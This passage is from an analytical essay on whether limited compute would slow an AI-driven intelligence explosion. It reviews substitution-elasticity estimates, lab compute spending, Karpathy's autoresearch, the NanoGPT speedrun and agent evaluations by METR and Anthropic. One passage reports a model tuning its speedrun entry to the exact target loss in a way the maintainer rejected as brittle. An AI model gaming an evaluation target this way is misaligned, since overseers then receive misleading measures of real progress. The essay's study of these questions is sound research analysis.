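where *α* is the weight on compute and *ρ* describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1, they are complements. *ρ* is then negative, so *L*^*ρ* vanishes as labour grows, and with compute fixed the pace approaches a ceiling of *α*^(1/*ρ*).

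Davidson works through this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights and a *ρ* of −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. The next table shows how quickly the pace approaches the ceiling for several values of *ρ*, again with equal weights.

| *ρ* | *σ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
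|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI had based their argument on an estimate that *σ* is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. That corresponds to the second row, so progress could never become even six times as fast. Davidson doubts that the figure applies to AI research, because such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of 2, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer or faster. In addition, AI researchers can run smaller experiments, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent option.

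His own range for *ρ* is −0.2 to 0. He derives it partly from his informed judgement of the ceiling on what unlimited labour could do, which is the quantity in dispute. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible.

Davidson concludes that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an explosion. He writes that, within his range, the value of *ρ* makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table it matters somewhat sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast at one end of the range and 32 times as fast at the other. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

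### From compute to the number of experiments

If *K* means compute, a low ceiling is hard to reconcile with the past. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so with a *ρ* of −0.4, a laboratory with a fixed staff could never gain more than a factor of 5.7 from extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010, while staff at leading laboratories has recently grown two to three times a year. With such a low ceiling, extra compute should be nearly worthless by now. Yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

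A defender of the ceiling can reply that raw compute is the wrong thing to count. Researchers want to know what will work in the next large model, and an experiment of a given size reveals less about that as the large models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version of the formula, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments,

*E* = *x* × (research compute / training compute).

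The factor *x* describes how well researchers extrapolate. It is 1 if only full-sized runs are informative, and 1,000 if researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size. In the second case, a laboratory whose research compute is a third of its training compute could run about 333 useful experiments instead of a third of one.

Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, which raises the limit on research speed as long as experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability. If they have to keep pace with the frontier, the gain cancels out, because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more capable. The laboratory could then run more near-frontier experiments only if it stopped advancing the frontier for a while.

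A higher *x*, by contrast, helps in either case. In the simplest form of the model, the ceiling is proportional to *E* when the inputs are complements. If automated researchers learned to extrapolate from runs a tenth of the present size, they would raise the ceiling tenfold without any more chips. Whitfill and Wu hold *x* constant, so their model leaves out the improvement that Eth and Davidson's reply most depends on.

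To see what the elasticity implies for an explosion, they write the growth of software quality *A* as

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*,

where *F* is research effort from the constant-elasticity formula and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how existing software affects the search for further improvements, and *λ* describes how much is lost when many researchers work at once. If labour and compute are substitutes, effort eventually grows in step with *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Growth is then explosive if *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If the inputs are complements, effort stops growing at the ceiling, and an explosion requires *φ* alone to exceed 1. In that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

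### What four laboratories bought

They estimated *σ* from how firms responded to prices. A firm that buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute for a given amount of research will follow

ln(research compute / employees) = constant + *σ* × ln(wage / price of compute).

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the firm uses ten times as much compute per employee when *σ* is 1, about three times as much when *σ* is 0.5, and a hundred times as much when *σ* is 2.

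The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one firm in one year. Compute per employee rose much faster than relative prices changed, which gave a *σ* of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation that allows for errors in the data. Subtracting two of the larger standard errors still leaves *σ* at about 1.3, so labour and compute look like substitutes.

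Near-frontier experiments have become more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu accounted for this by adding training compute to the regression, which lowered *σ* to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 in the simulation). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

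| Version of the estimate | *σ* with raw compute | *σ* with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute result is less secure than that suggests. When compute prices are calculated differently, it drops from above the dividing line of 1 to 0.89, about one standard error below the line. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1. The near-frontier estimates all stay well below 1.

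That consistency is less reassuring than it looks, because of how the paper measures research compute. Laboratories do not publish the figure, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the regression cannot draw on differences in how many of them laboratories ran.

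It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Subtracting it from both sides leaves only the number of employees to explain, so the estimate of −0.10 comes entirely from how hiring moved with prices and training compute. The first regression has a related flaw, because a laboratory's measured research compute rises whenever it trains a larger model, even if its researchers run no more experiments.

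Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Their other data are also rough, since the headcounts include sales and operations staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The model also treats all researchers as equally able. They see one sign against the raw-compute version, because adding training compute changed the estimate and should not have if that version were right. But a regression with so little independent data can shift for many reasons. It would be wrong to treat either number as a measurement of what laboratories need.

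### Scarcer experiments and steady progress

Davidson makes a historical argument that does not depend on these data. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If research depended on them, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and training compute by a factor of four to five. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor of between 7 and 64.

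The claim that progress held steady is the weaker half of the argument. Epoch AI collected estimates of software progress whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, so progress could have slowed substantially without the estimates showing it. The number of researchers also grew over the decade. If labour and experiments are moderate complements, more researchers could have offset some of the shortage of experiments. The history is therefore stronger evidence against an elasticity near zero than against one of 0.8.

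A world total may also be the wrong measure, since each laboratory relies mainly on its own experiments. Suppose a company's largest run used to cost $1 million and now costs $100 million. If its research budget grew in proportion, it can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of frontier scale, which together cost half as much as the large run. Near-frontier experiments could then be essential without ever having become scarce inside the company. This reply fails if the largest runs also grew faster than the companies' own compute, and there is little public data on that.

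For OpenAI, the recent trend may have gone the other way. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch AI notes that each earlier generation of GPT used around 100 times as much as the last. With a larger compute budget and a smaller final run, a lab can run more experiments at any given fraction of frontier size.

The reply also fits Josephson's point that a leading laboratory's "small" experiments can be large. With training compute growing four to five times a year, a run at 0.1% of today's frontier uses as much compute as the largest run of four or five years ago. Even if a laboratory makes all its discoveries in such runs, that doesn't show it could make them in runs of a fixed, tiny size. The scale-dependent improvements of the past decade are one reason to think it could not. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large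 runs because compute kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

Even when experiments are only 0.1% of frontier scale, limited compute means waiting for results. If the large run takes 90 days on the whole cluster, the 500 experiments take 45 days on the same chips. The laboratory can run them all at once and wait 45 days for any result, or run ten at a time and get a batch of results about every 22 hours. An automated laboratory would probably prefer the second, because each batch can guide the next. But however fast the researchers work, the cluster can run no more than 500 such experiments in 45 days.

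### How laboratories divide their compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, quantify the small share of research spending that goes to final training runs. They compare OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
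|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. For OpenAI, Epoch AI counted only the runs that produced released models, not the trial runs done to prepare for them.

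The totals for the Chinese companies come from their own documents, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. They divided each model's training compute by the chips' probable speed, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a price of about $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost MiniMax between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), although the spending total still includes research on those models.

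These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a bug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

At OpenAI, the remaining $4.5 billion was about nine times the cost of the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training. This difference in level does not bias their elasticity, because the regression's constant absorbs it. But it does show that the ratio, which they had to hold fixed for a decade, is poorly known.

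If all of the $4.5 billion had gone to experiments that each cost 1% of the final-run total, OpenAI could have run about 900 of them in the year, or 17 a week. The true number must be lower, since some of the money went elsewhere. The companies have not said how they divided their experiments between large and small ones. Ten thousand tiny runs could cost the same as a few dozen near-frontier ones, but the implications for automated research would be very different.

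Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of substitution inconclusive. They take a different route, which is to ask how much a more capable model has to speed up research for progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or human labour. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

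return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better software > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the first quantity, they divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the third, they find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The condition therefore holds if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

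To estimate the current value, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

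The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit. Also, experiments do not run faster when staff work faster. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution between labour and the other inputs is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is about 3% a point. If near-frontier experiments and labour are strong complements, the gain is even smaller.

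The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year (Ho's best guess) rather than threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The optimistic 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the 3% would not. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to rise as AI systems take over more of the research, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence about the next few years.

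Better data on experiments would reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how much they spend on experimental compute, how they divide it among kinds of research, and how both have changed. They found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for research. These systems may increasingly compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

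### Experiments on research itself

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had already learned most of what they could from historical data and now needed experiments. One of their proposals is to give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. Random assignment would remove a basic problem with the data from the four laboratories, where compute, wages, staff and ambitions all grew together.

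Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute. Because varying the size of human teams would be expensive, they propose using AI labour as a cheaper substitute. A laboratory could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

But a doubling is too small a change to settle the question. With equal weights, doubling labour alone makes research 1.41 times as fast if *ρ* is 0 and 1.40 times as fast if it is −0.2. No survey of managers could detect that difference, yet the first value implies no ceiling on the speedup from adding labour, and the second implies a ceiling of 32 times. Testing large cuts in compute would be more informative, and cheap. The next table shows the formula's predicted progress for a team with its usual staff and a thousandth of its usual compute.

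| Elasticity *σ* | Progress, as a share of the usual pace |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 33% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 0.83 (*ρ* of −0.2) | 1% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

A randomised study could distinguish between most of these if it ran long enough for the teams to adapt to their budgets. It would still measure only the improvements each team found at the sizes its budget allowed. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on whether methods from small runs keep working in large ones, but they concede that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

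## Automated researchers working with short runs

In 30 days, a laboratory can complete one 30-day training run, or 8,640 five-minute runs one after another on the same chips. The short runs give researchers thousands of chances to learn from a result and change course. AI agents can keep up with this pace, while people usually need more than five minutes to plan a change and write the code. An agent that spends as long on thinking and programming as on training would still complete 4,320 trials in the month.

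But each five-minute run uses only 1/8,640 of the compute of the long one, so the agent may learn thousands of things that are true only of tiny runs. Several experiments since 2025 show roughly what agents achieve with short runs.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a system called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits a single file containing a small language model and its training program, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures the loss on text held out from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. According to the blog Garry's List, the fixed time limit lets the agent compare any two changes, whether they affect the architecture, the optimizer or the batch size. Faster code also counts as an improvement,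 because the model then trains on more text in five minutes.

In one early session the agent ran 83 trials and kept 15 changes (18%), and in another it ran 276 and kept 29 (10.5%). *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the best-known session the agent ran 700 trials in two days and found 20 improvements (3%). At five minutes each, 700 trials in a row would take 58 hours, so either the two days are a round figure or some trials were shorter or overlapped. The lower success rates in the larger sessions may mean that improvements became harder to find, although the sessions did not necessarily start from the same code.

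Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 on eight H100 chips fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. So the changes carried over as a group to a larger model and a longer run, but this test cannot show which of the 20 helped. Some may have done nothing or even slowed training. The larger run still took only about 16 GPU-hours, roughly one two-millionth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

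One change from the 83-trial session shows how the best setting for a short run can be wrong for a long one. The agent halved the batch size from 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which allowed more updates in five minutes. A month earlier, Karpathy had sped up the larger model's training by raising its batch size to about a million tokens. Both choices may well have been right, since the critical batch size grows during training. But an agent that tested batch sizes only in five-minute runs would have lowered the larger model's batch size when it should have raised it.

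Other discoveries should depend less on the length of the run. For example, the agent noticed that one group of the model's parameters had no regularisation, which stops parameters from growing too large. The code's maintainers had missed this for months.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code it liked, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. In a second round, he told the agent to take ideas from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model quickly. The time fell to 1.65 hours, partly because of two changes in architecture and partly because people had already tested the speedrun ideas.

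Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to work this way, with many agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales". Testing at the larger scales would take up most of the time. Suppose a laboratory spends ten days on five-minute trials, ten days on half-day runs and ten days on one final run. It can run 2,880 trials, and if 3% succeed, it will have more than 80 changes to test in 20 half-day runs, so it would have to test them in groups of about four. The 21 longer runs would take up two thirds of the month, although they make up less than 1% of the experiments.

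### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun provides a longer history of research with short runs, most of it by people. Contestants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest training program holds the record. The starting point was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

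METR used an AI system to help classify the records by the origin of the main idea. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. The Muon optimizer was the only invention in the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records came from inventions. The early progress came mostly from catching up with published research, some of which had needed much larger experiments.

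Waiting for training runs is unlikely to have limited contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, long enough for almost 87,000 three-minute runs in sequence, and then fell by 20% in three months. METR (2026) interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, and both said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One comment from the interviews was that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". One contributor spent about 20 hours tinkering before finding the signal for a single record.

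METR estimates from the interviews that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the work behind the research papers they drew on. But it suggests that human labour limits progress when runs take only minutes. By Amdahl's law, automated researchers should bring their largest gains under these conditions.

### How agents did on the speedrun

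In 2025, they did badly. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. In each one, an agent received the previous record's program and had to make it faster. The researchers measured the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − human record).

If people had cut the time from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent got it down to 196, it would have recovered 20% of the speedup. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% on average. They did better with a description of the human solution, but still struggled to reproduce it.

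Each agent could test 20 versions of the program, and the researchers compared different ways of using these attempts. Twenty separate attempts, each starting from the original program, generally worked as well as or better than methods that built on earlier results. The agents therefore gained little from running their experiments in sequence, and a laboratory could have run all 20 at once and lost almost nothing. For the same reason, a longer chain of short runs would not have helped these agents much.

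The models in that test, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date. By April 2026, four official speedrun records credited an AI agent together with a person. METR considers all four genuine improvements but none deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these records, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

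METR therefore ran its own test, published in July 2026. It gave six AI models the program behind record 78, which trained in about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Each model had four machines with eight H100 chips apiece, enough for about 20,000 training runs if the machines ran constantly. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the program by roughly 1% and 1.5%, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

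The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress but had only found lucky runs. When METR repeated the training with their final programs, the gains vanished. Smaller improvements are harder to tell from luck because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so confirming a gain a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs. If eight runs are enough to confirm a 1% gain, a 0.1% gain needs 800, or 19 hours of training on one machine. These runs can be split across machines, so the wait need not grow as much as the total computing time.

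Waiting slowed the agents even when a run took only 86 seconds, because they could plan the next experiment in seconds. In earlier versions of the test, the agents had just one machine. METR found that when they could run several experiments in parallel and keep working in the meantime, they used up their thinking budget about twice as fast. METR describes this as anecdotal, but it is what we would expect if training time limits the speed of research.

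To compare agents with people, METR calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent would make more progress than a person and above which it would make less. For the four models that made real progress, the horizon ranged from $600 to $3,300. METR's suggested explanation is that people work more slowly but can make harder improvements. An agent quickly makes the improvements it can, and after that more money brings little, even if someone starts the same agent again.

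Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most of these sessions. METR thinks the agents ran many more experiments than they needed and that a better set-up would save a lot of money, but it doubts that this would raise the largest speed-up they reached. On this evidence, agents available in mid-2026 could run huge numbers of short experiments but got much less out of them than you would expect from so many.

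### Why a faster route to an old target may not help at the frontier

The speedrun is one source of the 700-fold fall in training time to GPT-2's loss that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026. METR mentions a very similar estimate by Parker Whitfill, a factor of 707 on the same hardware, and attributes part of it to throughput, which is how fast a program gets chips to calculate. METR also says the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which over seven years would give a factor of only 27 to 41. The remaining factor of roughly 20 would come from doing the operations faster, for example with less precise arithmetic.

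The savings in the speedrun seem to come mainly from needing fewer operations. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI systems to help estimate the number of operations each record required, and found that it fell roughly in line with training time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical about progress in general, and estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer, have brought a gain of perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018.

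We may learn little about new models even from a large and genuine fall in the time needed to reach an old target, because contestants can tune a program to that exact target. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, saved 0.55% by training a model past the end of its planned schedule until it hit the target loss. The speedrun's maintainer rejected this as brittle. He judged only about 70% of the best models' improvements good enough to adopt.

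Some savings become a smaller share of training time as runs get longer. A change that cuts one second of start-up time makes an 86-second run over 1% faster but doesn't noticeably speed up a 90-day run. Other changes may help a small network and harm a large one. GPT-2's loss is also much higher than that of current models, so a method could help a model reach that loss without teaching it anything that a frontier model still lacks.

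Muon, an idea from a speedrun, also succeeded in much larger models. The speedrun gave researchers a reason to try it at that scale, but they had to test it there to learn that it worked. METR expects some frontier research, such as work on running finished models more efficiently, to remain cheap to check. But it says laboratories may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know how well a new pretraining method works at the frontier.

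### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much larger speed-ups. Before releasing a model, the company gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

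These factors measure how much faster one piece of code ran. They do not mean that Anthropic trained Claude or completed research projects 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading them as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the code was originally. It considers the comparison between models more informative, because all the models were given the same task.

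The METR test shows how much the starting point matters. The best agents gained at most 1.5% on a program that dozens of people had already spent two years improving. Developers have also spent years optimising frontier training code. Each of Meta's H100 chips performed about 400 trillion operations a second while training Llama 3.1 405B, out of a maximum of about 990 trillion at the precision Meta mainly used. Perfect code for the same operations would have made the run about 2.5 times as fast, cutting it from 78 days to 32. A larger speed-up would have required fewer operations, less precise arithmetic or more chips.

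Faster code still helps with the small experiments in a research cycle. Researchers often write the programs for these experiments quickly and use them once. If an agent can spend a few minutes making such a program even three times as fast, a nine-hour experiment takes three hours.

Anthropic also had agents work on the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers scored methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. In about a week, two people found a method that closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of compute. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents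 a clear number to improve.

AI laboratories have published little about how long their experiments take. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but gives no figures for how long experiments take or how long researchers spend waiting. Researchers could be running more experiments because agents save them work, because each experiment is smaller, or because the company has more chips. OpenAI notes that its compute has grown a great deal since 2025 and may become a more important limit as other limits ease. Its researchers increasingly use agents to monitor runs, which could help them stop failed experiments sooner.

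### Predicting results instead of running experiments

Researchers could skip some experiments if they could predict the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn to make such predictions. The model read descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and predicted which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Wen and colleagues took the ideas and results from conference papers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, let it search for related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

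The system chose correctly 77% of the time. It scored 64.4% on a set of pairs about language processing, while 25 human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model without the special training, also did no better than guessing on the full test. The trained system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some by an AI system.

The lower figure is probably the better guide for an automated laboratory, which would mostly want predictions about new ideas. Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample, since researchers seldom publish methods that fail. Even if a prediction is correct for a paper's experiments, the idea that did better there may not do so in a much larger model.

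Karpathy's session gives a sense of what such accuracy would be worth. In 700 trials the agent found 20 improvements. Suppose it had first asked a predictor about each change and tested only the promising ones, and that the predictor was equally accurate for good and bad changes. (Judging a single change is a different task from choosing between two, so this is only an illustration.)

| Accuracy of the predictor | Trials to run | Improvements found |
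|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 700 | 20 |
| 63.6% | 260 | 13 |
| 77% | 172 | 15 |
| 95% | 53 | 19 |

With five-minute trials, a predictor that is right 77% of the time would save less than two days, too little to justify missing a quarter of the improvements. If each trial took a day and the trials had to run one after another, it would save almost a year and a half. Prediction is therefore most useful when experiments are slow, but that is also when researchers have the fewest past results for training a predictor.

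A researcher can also save time by choosing a better next step, even without predicting its exact result. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken the work in an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

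Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In a separate 127 cases where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent that always overruled the researcher would have avoided some wasted experiments but caused others. To save time overall, it would also have to recognise when the researcher was wrong, and Anthropic's test did not measure that ability.
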